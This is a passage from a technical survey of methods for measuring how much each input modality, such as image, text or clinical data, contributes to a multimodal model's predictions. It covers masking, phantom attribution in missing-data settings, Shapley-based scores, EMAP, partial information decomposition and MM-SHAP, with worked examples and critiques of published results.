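The mean pixel value of an image replaces its hidden patches, and the mean over the dataset replaces hidden numbers in a table. Using the same image's mean reduces the contrast between a patch and its surroundings, but it doesn't fully meet Covert and colleagues' second requirement because the mean still depends on the hidden pixels.

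The team tested the method on three medical tasks. The first was labelling 3,677 pairs of chest X-rays and reports, with the label words removed from the reports. The second was detecting eye diseases from 16,266 photos of the retina and seven facts about each patient, such as age and years with diabetes. The third was predicting the time to relapse in 444 people with head and neck cancer, from a 3D outline of the tumour and nine facts about the patient.

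Each network combined an image encoder with an encoder for the other data. The image encoder was either ResNet, a convolutional network, or ViT, a transformer that works on image patches. The other encoder was either LLaMA II, a large language model, or an MLP, a simple network of fully connected layers. The table shows the image's share of the total contribution.

| Network | Chest X-rays | Retina photos | Tumour outlines |
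|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet + LLaMA II | 18% | not tested | not tested |
| ViT + LLaMA II | 13% | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet + MLP | 59% | 92% | 65% |
| ViT + MLP | 2% | 67% | 0% |

In all three tasks, replacing ViT with ResNet raised the image's share. Gapp and colleagues also noticed that the modality with the larger share tended to predict better on its own, and suggested that the method may reflect this. The pattern holds in six of the eight cases. One exception is the tumour network with a 0% image share, where the image was the better predictor. The other is the ResNet and MLP network for chest X-rays, which has a 59% image share even though a ResNet trained only on the X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.677, against 0.921 for an MLP trained only on the reports. A network can rely more on the less informative modality, so neither exception proves the method wrong.

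A more serious problem is that the 59% figure depends on how finely the inputs are divided. It comes from dividing each X-ray into 196 patches and each report into single words. In an appendix, Gapp and colleagues tried 36 combinations of part sizes on this network. With 16 patches and 16 pieces of text, which they consider a balanced choice, the image's share was 24%, so the text became the more important modality even though the network, data and reference were the same. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the paper that larger patches make no substantial difference to the estimate.

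Finer division mostly raised the image's share but lowered the text's share. The text's share probably fell because of redundancy: if a report mentions a finding twice, hiding either mention alone changes the output little, while hiding both changes it a lot. The image's share may have risen because every grey patch disturbs the network slightly, whatever it covers, and these disturbances add up. If each patch shifted the output by 0.01 for this reason alone, 196 patches would contribute 1.96 and 16 patches only 0.16. The study can't confirm this explanation, and it doesn't show that 24% is closer to the truth than 59%.

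For the tumours, the team used eight large blocks, because smaller ones would not have hidden enough of the tumour. They acknowledge that nobody has a general rule for choosing the block size, that masking can itself disturb a model, and that the method doesn't separate effects that depend on two modalities together.

### Credit for tests that nobody performed

A modality may also be missing because the test was never done, not because the analyst removed the data. Wan and colleagues report that nearly 30% of modality measurements are missing from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's research dataset. Software then fills in the missing values so that the model can run, and an attribution method may attribute part of the prediction to those values.

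In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) calls this phantom attribution and measures how common it is. The study used 307 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. All 307 had complete data in six modalities: MRI, amyloid PET (a brain scan for a protein linked to Alzheimer's), spinal fluid, a genetic risk marker, cognitive tests and demographics. Kamalov always kept cognitive tests and demographics, since any clinic can collect them, and hid each of the 15 possible combinations of the other four.

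The model turned each modality into one token and passed the tokens through a small transformer, which predicted the probability of dementia within 36 months. Kamalov compared five ways of handling the hidden modalities:

- Mean imputation fills in the training mean of every feature.
- Multiple imputation draws 20 sets of plausible values based on the available modalities, and averages the results.
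- The indicator method fills in the mean and adds a flag that marks the modality as missing.
- The placeholder method inserts a learned vector.
- Dropout removes the token altogether.

Kamalov then computed an exact Shapley value for each of the six modalities. The phantom share is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the hidden modalities, divided by the same sum over all six. A hidden modality provides no information about the patient, so Kamalov argues that its share should be zero.

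The calculation replaces data twice. First, the missing-data method fills the gap left by the hidden test, and the model receives this filled-in record. The Shapley calculation then switches modalities on and off in that record, so it needs a reference, meaning values to use for a modality that is off. Kamalov used two references, the training mean and real data from a background sample of training participants. The table shows the average phantom shares and each method's AUROC when modalities were missing.

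| Method | AUROC | Phantom share, mean reference | Phantom share, background reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Indicator | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Placeholder | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Dropout | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

The 0.000 is a perfect result only by construction. Suppose the PET scan is missing. Mean imputation fills it in with the average PET values, and the mean reference uses the same values when PET is switched off. Switching PET on or off therefore changes nothing, whichever other modalities are present, so its Shapley value must be 0. This would be true of any model, even one that relied entirely on PET.

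With the background reference, "PET off" means using the real PET values of other participants, which can give a different result from filling in the mean. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for people with low amyloid and 90% for people with high amyloid, and half the participants are in each group. Its average prediction is 50%. At the average amyloid level it might predict 20%, because the risk rises steeply only at higher levels. Filling in the mean then appears to lower the risk by 30 points, although nobody measured this patient's amyloid.

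The phantom shares of the other methods changed less because their fillers didn't match either reference, so neither reference forced the shares to be zero. Multiple imputation fills in values that vary with the patient's other results. The indicator method fills in the mean, but its "missing" flag distinguishes the filled-in modality from the reference. A placeholder vector or an absent token also differs from a token made from average values.

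The same artefact could occur with other methods. For example, the placeholder method would also score zero if the learned placeholder were the reference. Kamalov mentions using each method's own filler as the reference, but the reported shares can't have been calculated that way, because those for the placeholder and dropout methods are not zero.

The phantom shares of the placeholder and dropout methods fell by about a third. With the mean reference, the indicator method had a clearly lower phantom share than either, but with the background reference the three were statistically indistinguishable.

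Kamalov had expected placeholder and dropout to give missing tests little or no credit. One explanation offered for the result is that missingness can be informative, since patients who skip a PET scan or a spinal tap may differ from those who don't. This is doubtful here because the models were trained on people with complete data, and modalities were removed only at random for the placeholder and dropout models, so they couldn't learn which patients skip tests. A simpler explanation is that a model can reasonably make one prediction when PET is unknown and another when PET is known to be average. In that case, some of the phantom share reflects the comparison with the reference rather than invented evidence. Kamalov accepts that the measure can't separate the effect of made-up values from that of knowing a test is missing.

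Phantom shares grew as more tests were missing. With one missing, the average share ranged from 0.046 for the indicator method to 0.104 for multiple imputation, and with four missing, it ranged from 0.280 to 0.447 across methods. When only one test was missing, PET had the largest phantom share and the genetic marker the smallest. PET also had the largest effect when Kamalov put the real data back, changing the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the method. In a separate part of the study, language models that turned the scores into written reports were more likely to cite missing tests as evidence when the phantom share was higher.

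Kamalov recommends always stating the reference and using the background sample by default. The background sample avoids the automatic zero, but it is a form of marginal replacement, so it can pair one person's brain scan with another's spinal fluid results.

Wan and colleagues instead built a network that tags each modality as observed or generated and calculates contributions while making its prediction. When they hid the genetic data of ADNI participants and let the network generate a replacement, the contribution of genetics fell from 27.5% to 16.8%. Part of this fall comes from the formula itself, which reduces the weight of generated modalities by giving them a learned reliability below 1, while observed ones get a reliability of 1. Removing both the tags and the reliability values lowered the F1 score by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs.

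## Splitting the credit when modalities overlap or interact

In the earlier example of a chest X-ray and a report, the model's log-odds were 0 with neither input, 3 with only the image, 1 with only the text and 6 with both, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. The rules for calculating a contribution differ in how they treat this extra 2.

### Three rules for two modalities

The image's solo effect is v(image) − v(nothing) = 3, and its leave-one-out effect is v(both) − v(text) = 5. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its players. Here, it averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could return. If the image returns first, it adds 3 and the text then adds 3. If the text returns first, it adds 1 and the image then adds 5. The averages are 4 for the image and 2 for the text.

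| | Image | Text | Sum | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 3 | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| Leave-one-out effect | 5 | 3 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 6 | 66.7% |

The remainder is called the interaction:

v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(nothing) = 6 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 2

Solo effects leave out the interaction. Leave-one-out effects count it twice, once for each modality, because removing either one eliminates it. Shapley values assign half of the interaction to each modality, so only they add up to 6 here.

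A positive interaction means that the modalities' combined effect is larger than the sum of their solo effects, and a negative one means that they overlap. But the sign depends on the output scale. In the same example, the interaction measured in probabilities is about −0.19, partly because a probability can't rise above 1.

The image leads the text by 2 under all three rules. A modality's leave-one-out effect is v(both) minus the other modality's value, so the two leave-one-out effects differ by v(image) − v(text), as do the two solo effects. The Shapley value averages each modality's solo and leave-one-out effects, so it keeps the same difference. With two modalities, the choice of rule therefore changes the shares but not the order.

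This holds only for signed values. Suppose the image alone scores −3, the text alone scores 1, and both together score 1. The solo effects are −3 for the image and 1 for the text, and the leave-one-out effects are 0 and 4. The text is ahead by 4 on both measures. An analyst who drops the minus signs would rank the image first by solo effect and the text first by leave-one-out effect.

### Rankings that change with three modalities

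With three or more modalities, their ranking can change even when the analyst keeps the signs. Suppose modalities A and B contain the same information. Each scores 5 alone, and they score 5 together. Modality C adds 2 whatever else is present, so the full score is 7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

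C is the only modality with a leave-one-out effect, because A and B can each replace the other. But C has the smallest solo effect, and its Shapley value is also the smallest, though only by a small margin. A adds 5 in the half of the orders where it is restored before B and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2.5.

For n modalities, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, write the Shapley value of modality i as a sum over every set S that does not contain i:

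φ(i) = sum of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of modalities in S, and the factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the modalities in S return before i. With three modalities, the factor is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single modality and 1/3 for the other two together. For A, this gives 5/3 + 0 + 5/6 + 0 = 2.5.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

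- Efficiency: the values add up to v(everything) − v(nothing).
- Symmetry: two modalities that add the same amount to every combination get equal credit.
- Dummy: a modality that adds a fixed amount to every combination, as C does, gets that amount.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. This means that the value for a dataset's average score is the average of the values for its examples.

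The rule is unique only if all four conditions are required. Many other rules also add up to the total, such as splitting the interaction in proportion to the solo effects, which would give the image 4.5 and the text 1.5 in the X-ray example. Whether the equal split is fairer is a matter of convention, because the four scores don't show that the image and the text each produced half of the interaction.

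The Shapley value also depends on how many modalities overlap. If a hospital adds a third test with the same information as A and B, each of the three gets 5/3, or about 1.7. C then moves from last place to first, even though its role hasn't changed and the model could be just as accurate as before.

In a recent study on hearing aids, *MERIT*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) built a network that identifies which of four talkers a person is listening to. It uses five recorded streams: brain signals from an electroencephalogram (EEG), gaze, head motion, movement in the scene, and the part of the scene the person is looking at. For each of the 32 combinations of streams, they kept those streams intact, shuffled the others between test examples, and measured accuracy. Shapley values then divide the accuracy above the fully shuffled baseline among the five streams.

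A network that used only EEG reached an accuracy of 0.69, and EEG received a credit of 0.397. The network with all five streams reached 0.82, but EEG's credit fell to 0.222, below the 0.287 for the part of the scene the person was looking at. Alavi and Williamson conclude that the extra streams let the network rely less on brain signals. This is a concern for a device meant to work when people listen to someone they aren't looking at.

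But EEG's credit could fall by this much even if the network used the EEG exactly as before. In the example above, A's Shapley value would be 5 without B and is 2.5 with it, while its solo effect stays at 5. Such overlap is likely with accuracy because it can't exceed 1, so from a baseline of 0.27, two streams that each add 0.4 alone can't add 0.8 together. EEG's solo effect in the five-stream network would be a better test. If it were still close to 0.4, the network would be using the EEG about as well as before, and the other streams would mostly duplicate its information.

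### Removing the interaction from a model

An analyst can also measure interaction by constructing a version of the model without any. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call their method EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive function projection. An additive model gives each text a score and each image a score, and adds the two. EMAP finds the additive model closest to the original in four steps:

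1. Run the original model on every text paired with every image in the test set, including mismatched pairs. With N examples, this gives N² outputs.
2. Average each text's outputs over all the images, and each image's outputs over all the texts.
3. For each real example, add its text average to its image average and subtract the average of all N² outputs.
4. Compare the accuracy of these new predictions with the original model's accuracy.

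Suppose there are only two patients. The first patient's image and report together score 6, and the second patient's score 0. The first image scores 3 with the second report, and the second image scores 1 with the first report. The first image averages 4.5 across both reports, the first report averages 3.5 across both images, and the overall average is 2.5. EMAP's prediction for the first patient is therefore 4.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 5.5 instead of 6.

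Hessel and Lee prove that no additive model comes closer to the original outputs than EMAP, measured by squared error over all N² pairs. But nearly all of those pairs are mismatched (with 500 examples, only 500 of the 250,000 are real), so EMAP has the same weakness as marginal replacement when the modalities correlate.

The first test of the method used artificial data that a model can only classify by multiplying features from the two modalities. Applying the method lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. For LXMERT, the image-and-text model from earlier, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one large set of questions about photos and from 60.3% to 41.0% on another. Both datasets were balanced to make shortcuts harder.

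The results were very different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the intent of an Instagram post or the sentiment of a tweet. On six, EMAP's predictions performed about as well as the original model's. On the seventh, which concerned how a tweet's image and text relate, performance fell by 2.4 points.

On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model reached 76.1% accuracy and a more flexible one reached 80.9%. The flexible model's EMAP version still reached 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain must have come from better use of each modality separately, for example by combining features within the text, rather than from combining image and text.

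EMAP can miss interactions that don't change the final answer. For example, a model must combine two yes/no inputs to output 1 only when both are 1. EMAP's prediction is 0.75 when both are 1 and at most 0.25 in every other case, so a cut-off at 0.5 gives the same answers as the model and accuracy does not fall. Hessel and Lee found that additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 yes/no functions of two such inputs. The exceptions are XOR, which is true when the inputs differ, and its opposite. With three yes/no features per modality, additive models could not exactly reproduce any of more than five million randomly generated functions. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the model doesn't need interactions to do well on this dataset, but a harder dataset might require them.

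### Scores for cooperation and interaction

Hu and colleagues compute each modality's Shapley value for accuracy and divide it by the full model's accuracy. They replace a missing modality with zeros. When all modalities are missing, they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, because a network's output for an all-zero input depends on arbitrary details of training. They also report a cooperation score, which for two modalities is the interaction in accuracy.

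The choice of empty score, the score assigned when the model has no modalities to use, can make every modality look unimportant. On a dataset for recognising sentiment from speech and transcripts, the networks were about 80% accurate, but text's contribution score was only 10% to 12% and audio's was about 0%. Always guessing "positive" was right 71% of the time, which left only about nine points of accuracy to divide between the modalities.

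Their third dataset contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to judge whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The team treated each sentence as a modality. An early-fusion network was 82.5% accurate, and its scores were 21.3 for the premise, 38.3 for the hypothesis and 42.5 for cooperation. A late-fusion network was 69.8% accurate, with a cooperation score of 10.6.

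With two modalities, Hu and colleagues' Shapley score agrees with the leave-one-out score from *Perceptual Score* only when the modalities don't interact. Hu and colleagues state that the two scores measure the same thing whenever there are two modalities, but their own results contradict this. In the early-fusion network, the premise's leave-one-out score was 42.9, about twice its Shapley score of 21.3. Adding half of the cooperation score, also 21.3, to the Shapley score gives 42.6, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

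Scores based on accuracy can't detect an interaction that a model uses without benefiting from it. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, therefore measure interactions in the model's output probabilities. Their method, InterSHAP, uses the Shapley interaction index. For modalities i and j, it calculates

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

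for every set S of the other modalities, and takes a weighted average. Half of the result is the interaction of i with j, and the other half is that of j with i. A modality's own term is its Shapley value minus its interactions with all the others. InterSHAP is the sum of the interactions divided by the sum of all terms, after dropping the minus signs.

With the scores 0, 3, 1 and 6, each half of the interaction is 1. The image's own term is 4 − 1 = 3 and the text's is 2 − 1 = 1, which are their solo effects. InterSHAP is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 33%, and the image and text get 50% and 17%. (These figures use log-odds for illustration. In probabilities they would differ.)

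InterSHAP drops the minus signs, so it also counts overlap as interaction. For A, B and C, the interaction between A and B is −5. The modalities' own terms are 5, 5 and 2, so the InterSHAP score is 5/17, or 29%, even though no modality depends on another to contribute. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to combine complementary evidence.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial datasets of 20,000 examples. When one modality contained all the information, a neural network's score was 0.2%. When the label depended on an XOR of both modalities, the score was 98.0%. When both contained the same information, it was 38.6%, at least some of which could be the kind of overlap just described. On random data with nothing to learn, it was 57.8%, because the network had still picked up patterns that combined the modalities. EMAP measured almost no interaction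 on the random data because those patterns didn't improve performance.

The test was less clear with more modalities. On the XOR datasets, the score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues give two likely reasons. Their version of XOR is true only if exactly one modality contains a 1, so two 1s settle the answer and the model doesn't always need every modality. The networks also learned the larger tasks less well. But they can't rule out a fault in InterSHAP, which considers modalities in pairs and may not fully capture effects that require three or four at once. The number of combinations to run also doubles with each additional modality.

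InterSHAP can be computed for a single example or a whole dataset, and the two can give different results. The dataset version averages each interaction over all examples before taking its absolute value, so a model whose modalities reinforce each other in half of the examples and undercut each other in the rest could score 0%, even though the average of its single-example scores would be well above zero.

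Tests on medical data showed little interaction overall. On a dataset of RNA and protein measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells of four types, InterSHAP was 1.9% for early fusion, 1.5% for intermediate fusion and 0.4% for late fusion. Wenderoth and colleagues report that predictions for the two rarest cell types depended much more on interactions. Those types made up about 6% of the cells, so they had little effect on overall performance, and EMAP detected no interaction.

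The other dataset came from 36,212 intensive-care records, with hourly measurements as one modality and facts such as age as the other. For predicting a group of diagnoses, the InterSHAP score was 1.2% for a simple network and 6.8% for a more complex one. For predicting death, the scores were 11.0% and 12.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

A related method, MultiSHAP, works on smaller units. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as measuring interactions between image patches and text tokens and separating those that strengthen a prediction from those that suppress it. There are far too many combinations of patches and tokens to run them all, so MultiSHAP samples them at random, which still takes a lot of computation.

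### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Two modalities can have an interaction of zero even when they overlap in some respects and complement each other in others, because the two effects can cancel out. Partial information decomposition (PID) tries to measure these effects separately. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an input reduces uncertainty about a target. PID divides the information that two modalities provide together into four parts: the unique information of each, redundancy (information available from either one) and synergy (information available only from both together).

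*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example that can be restated with coin flips. The target is the result of three flips, worth one bit each. The image shows the first two results, and the text shows the second. The image also shows whether the third result matches a random key, and the text shows the key. So the first flip is unique to the image, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both inputs.

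*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) sets out how these parts relate to quantities that are easier to measure:

- information from the image alone = unique to the image + redundancy
- information the image adds to the text = unique to the image + synergy

These are the solo and leave-one-out effects, with information as the score. The interaction is the leave-one-out effect minus the solo effect, so it equals synergy minus redundancy. In the coin example, it is 1 − 1 = 0. The image's solo effect, leave-one-out effect and Shapley value are therefore all 2 bits, and the text's are all 1 bit. The three rules agree, but their results don't show that one of the three bits is duplicated and another needs both modalities.

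Separating synergy from redundancy requires a further definition, because the measurable quantities provide only three equations for four unknowns. Most of this work uses the definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It considers every joint distribution of image, text and target that preserves how each input relates to the target but can change how images and texts occur together. The image's unique information is the smallest amount of information that the image adds to the text in any of these distributions. Synergy is the total information in the real data minus the smallest total in any of them.

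Searching through all these distributions is hard when the inputs are long lists of numbers. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* describes existing methods as computationally intensive and inaccurate for such data, so published values are estimates that may have large errors.

PID measures informativeness when the target is the correct answer, and something closer to reliance when the target is the model's own answer. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) used the models' own answers as the target, rather than the correct answers, for 26 models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model with both modalities, then replaced the embeddings of one modality at a time with random noise of the same average and spread.

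Redundancy and vision-only information were small throughout. Synergy made up a larger share of the information on a general test of visual reasoning and on a test of whether models report objects that aren't there. On medical questions and questions about relations between objects, synergy was lower and language-only information was higher.

The results depend on the noise. The project page for *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* describes the single-modality tests as approximate and says the method needs a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't cover open-ended ones. Still, there is some evidence that such figures reflect how models behave. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* reports that a model's profile predicts how sensitive it is to changes in each modality.

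### Shares based on unique information

In November 2025, Amit and colleagues proposed turning PID into a contribution share for each modality. Their method uses the numbers inside a trained model and needs no removal or retraining:

1. Run the model on a dataset and extract embeddings for the text, the image and the output.
2. Sort each kind of embedding into clusters, and count how often the clusters occur together.
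3. Find the distribution that preserves the text–output and image–output counts while making text and image together as uninformative about the output as possible. The algorithm alternates between two updates, one that restores the required counts and one that recalculates a comparison distribution in which every output is equally likely for a given text and image.
4. Calculate the four parts, and divide each modality's unique information by the sum of the two unique parts.

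Earlier solvers for step 3 either become extremely slow as the number of clusters grows or require training another network. The new algorithm avoids both problems and provably converges to a single best solution.

In tests of four vision-language models on five benchmarks, the text's share was mostly between 53% and 61%. The main exceptions came from a benchmark on judging whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photos, where the text's share ranged from 49% for PaliGemma2 to 65% for the small SmolVLM. In a separate comparison of fusion methods, the image's share was 55% when attention ran from image to text and 39% when it ran from text to image.

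In the published version, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to six models and six benchmarks, and attributed a persistent imbalance between the modalities to low synergy. Shekhar, a member of the team, reports in the blog post *VLMs Are Mostly Reading, Not Looking* that text has the larger share in 35 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, with a maximum of 81% for SmolVLM on questions about photos. Shekhar also concludes that larger models are no more balanced, because text's share differs by less than 5 percentage points between the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

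Some of these figures look unreliable. Three of the six text shares for the larger Qwen3-VL match those of a different model, BLIP, to two decimal places, which undermines the comparison of sizes. For all four models in both lists, the shares on CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated shapes, match the November figures for pairs of photos. For LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photos, the text's share rose from 58% in November to 72% in the later table.

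The November paper has a similar problem with individual examples. For the question "Is it overcast?", it lists 0.35 bits of unique information for the text and 0.86 for the image. By the paper's formula, the text's share is 29%, but the paper lists it as 57%.

A more basic problem is that the method's shares are undefined whenever two inputs have the same statistical relation to the output, including when a model needs both modalities equally. In that case, one of the distributions permitted by the definition of unique information makes the inputs identical, so neither adds anything to the other. Both then have zero unique information, and each share is 0 divided by 0. This happens in the validation test by Amit and colleagues, who generated outputs by adding or multiplying two independent random inputs. The method gave each input about 50%, which looks right but can only come from estimation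 errors, such as small differences between the clusters.

Even when the formula is defined, it can leave out a modality's contribution. In the coin example, the image has one unique bit and the text has none, so the image's share is 100%, although the third flip can't be read without a key in the text. The image's share by Shapley value would be 67%.

It is also unclear what the share measures. It is closer to reliance than to informativeness in the usual sense, because the method ignores the correct answers and counts wrong predictions as much as right ones. But the method only measures which embeddings and outputs occur together, without changing an input to see whether the output changes. The share also depends on where the embeddings come from. In the later layers of a vision-language model, the vectors at the text positions may have absorbed information from the image through attention,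 and the method would then credit that information to the text.

One of the team's own experiments suggests caution in treating the share as a measure of how much the model relies on each modality. Adding noise to the images raised the image's share from 43% to 45%. Most people would expect a damaged input to contribute less, though a model could conceivably respond more to a noisy image. The share is best described as an estimate of how strongly each modality's embeddings are uniquely associated with the model's output.

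### Whether to give each modality a single share

The case for including interactions in one share per modality is mostly practical. A single share is easy to compare between models, and Shapley values account for the whole score. Listing interactions separately soon becomes unmanageable, since five modalities have 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more. It also still involves arbitrary choices. Wenderoth and colleagues name two alternatives to the interaction index they used, and measuring the score in log-odds rather than probability can reverse the sign of an interaction. A hospital that has to divide the credit for a prediction among departments needs some rule for sharing the interaction, and an equal split is at least easy to defend.

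The objection to Shapley values is that very different models can have identical shares. In each of these three models, v(nothing) is 0 and both modalities have a Shapley value of 3.

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Loss if the image is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds separate evidence | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Has the same evidence twice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

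"Image 50%, text 50%" is correct for all of these models, but a broken scanner would not affect the second and would leave the third with no evidence. The split therefore doesn't show how a model would handle missing data or whether it combines its inputs.

The case against splitting the credit seems stronger when there are only two modalities, because publishing the four scores takes no more effort than publishing a share, and readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer. With more modalities, a reasonable compromise is to report each one's solo and leave-one-out effects next to its Shapley value. A solo effect well above the leave-one-out effect suggests that the modality overlaps with others, while one well below it suggests that the modality carries information the model can use only in combination with others.

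## Adding up token and feature scores

Most of the Shapley calculations so far have treated each modality as one player, so that the whole X-ray is either present or missing. Many published scores are instead calculated by estimating a Shapley value for every word and every image patch, then adding up the values within each modality. The total is called a pooled Shapley value, whereas treating each modality as one player gives a group Shapley value. Pooling also shows which words and patches mattered, but the two approaches can divide the credit between image and text very differently.

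### How MM-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank's method, MM-SHAP, calculates a text share and an image share for a single prediction, such as the probability that a caption matches a photo. It has four steps:

1. Divide the photo into patches, using more and smaller patches when the text is longer.
2. Run the model on many versions of the input, each with a random set of words and patches hidden. A mask token replaces each hidden word, and black pixels replace each hidden patch.
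3. From the changes in the output, estimate a Shapley value φ for every word and patch.
4. Add up the absolute values within each modality, and divide by the total.

In symbols, the last step is:

- Φ(text) = sum of |φ| over all text tokens
- Φ(image) = sum of |φ| over all image patches
- text share = Φ(text) / (Φ(text) + Φ(image))

For example, if three words have values of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 and two patches have values of 0.3 and 0.1, the absolute values total 0.6 for the text and 0.4 for the image, so the text share is 60%. The analyst averages the shares of all examples to get a figure for a dataset.

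The method blackens patches before the image enters the model, so that nothing about a hidden patch can leak in through its neighbours. It gives no credit to the special markers that a model adds to a text, because these collect information from both modalities. (The Shapley formula printed in the paper lacks a division by the number of tokens, but this makes no difference to the shares.)

An input with p words and patches has 2^p possible combinations of them. Captioned photos average about 40 words and patches, which gives more than a trillion combinations. MM-SHAP runs the model on only 2p + 1 of them, or 81 when p is 40. On Parcalabescu and Frank's graphics card, this took 2 to 15 seconds per example, depending on the model.

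The figure of 2p + 1 probably comes from a standard sampling scheme. The SHAP software library goes through the features in a random order and then in the reverse of that order. ModelOriented, a collection of R packages, documents a similar scheme that starts with all features present, switches them off one at a time, and then switches them back on.

In the earlier X-ray example, this takes five runs, which score 6, 1, 0, 3 and 6 if the image is removed first. Each input changes the score twice, and averaging its two effects gives the same Shapley values as before, 4 for the image and 2 for the text. A single pass is exact if features interact only in pairs. When three or more interact, the estimate depends on the random order.

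Parcalabescu and Frank consider 2p + 1 runs enough for dataset averages, because the random errors average out. They used ten times as many runs for the individual predictions they discuss in detail.

The number of patches is also a choice. Parcalabescu and Frank wanted roughly as many patches as text tokens, and most of their examples had 16 patches. This stops a long text from outweighing an image just because it has more pieces, but it also pulls the result towards an even split. If every piece had the same score, 20 text tokens and 20 patches would give the text a 50% share, and 24 text tokens and 16 patches would give it 60%. A text share near 50% could therefore come from a balanced model or from scores that are mostly noise.

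Later work applies nearly the same formula to other kinds of data. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) covers models that answer in sentences. Each input token therefore has a separate Shapley value for every token of the answer, and the method adds up all the absolute values. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to compare the contributions of sound and video in speech recognition.

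### Why pooled and group values differ

Suppose a model outputs 1 only if one image feature and n text tokens are all present, and 0 otherwise. Restoring these inputs one at a time changes the output only when the last one is added. Each input comes last in 1/(n + 1) of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(n + 1). Adding up the text tokens' values gives text a share of n/(n + 1), or 90% if there are nine tokens.

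When the players are whole modalities, there are only two orders, one with the image last and one with the text last. Each modality therefore gets one half, whatever n is.

The pooled share also depends on how the tokeniser splits words. If another tokeniser splits the same text into 18 tokens instead of nine, the text's pooled share rises from 90% to 95%, even though the prediction depends on all of the text in both cases.

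*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) explains where such gaps come from. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the players involved. If one patch and three words interact, adding up the individual scores gives the text three quarters of the interaction, while treating each modality as a single player gives it half. If one patch and one word interact, both calculations give the text half. Interactions between pairs of features therefore can't create a gap, but larger ones usually do.

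Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that pooled and group values are equal under two conditions:

- The model is additive across groups, meaning that its output is a sum of parts that each use the features of only one group.
- The groups are statistically independent, so the features in one reveal nothing about those in another.

Under these conditions, a group adds the same amount whichever other groups are present, and both calculations give that amount. The proof applies to sums of signed scores.

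Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues use conditional replacement, which fills in missing features with values that fit the remaining data. Suppose a model uses only one image feature, and two words in the report always carry the same information as that feature. Any one of the three is enough to determine the prediction, so each gets a third of the credit. The text gets 67% if the two words' scores are added together, but 50% if the text is scored as a single group. With a fixed or marginal reference, it would get nothing either way. MM-SHAP uses fixed references, so additivity alone would be enough for its summed signed values to match the group scores.

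Real multimodal models rarely meet these conditions. Early fusion is designed to let modalities interact, and an image and its caption are about the same thing. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so breaking them doesn't always produce a gap.

Jullum and colleagues measured the gap in simulations with ten features, sorted into three or five groups. For linear models, the gap grew as the features became more correlated, but adding products of features from different groups made little difference. For a non-linear model with interactions between groups, the gap was large even when the features were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involved only two features, and Au and colleagues' reasoning implies that such pairs create no gap. Jullum and colleagues estimated every score from 1,000 random samples, so sampling error may explain the result.

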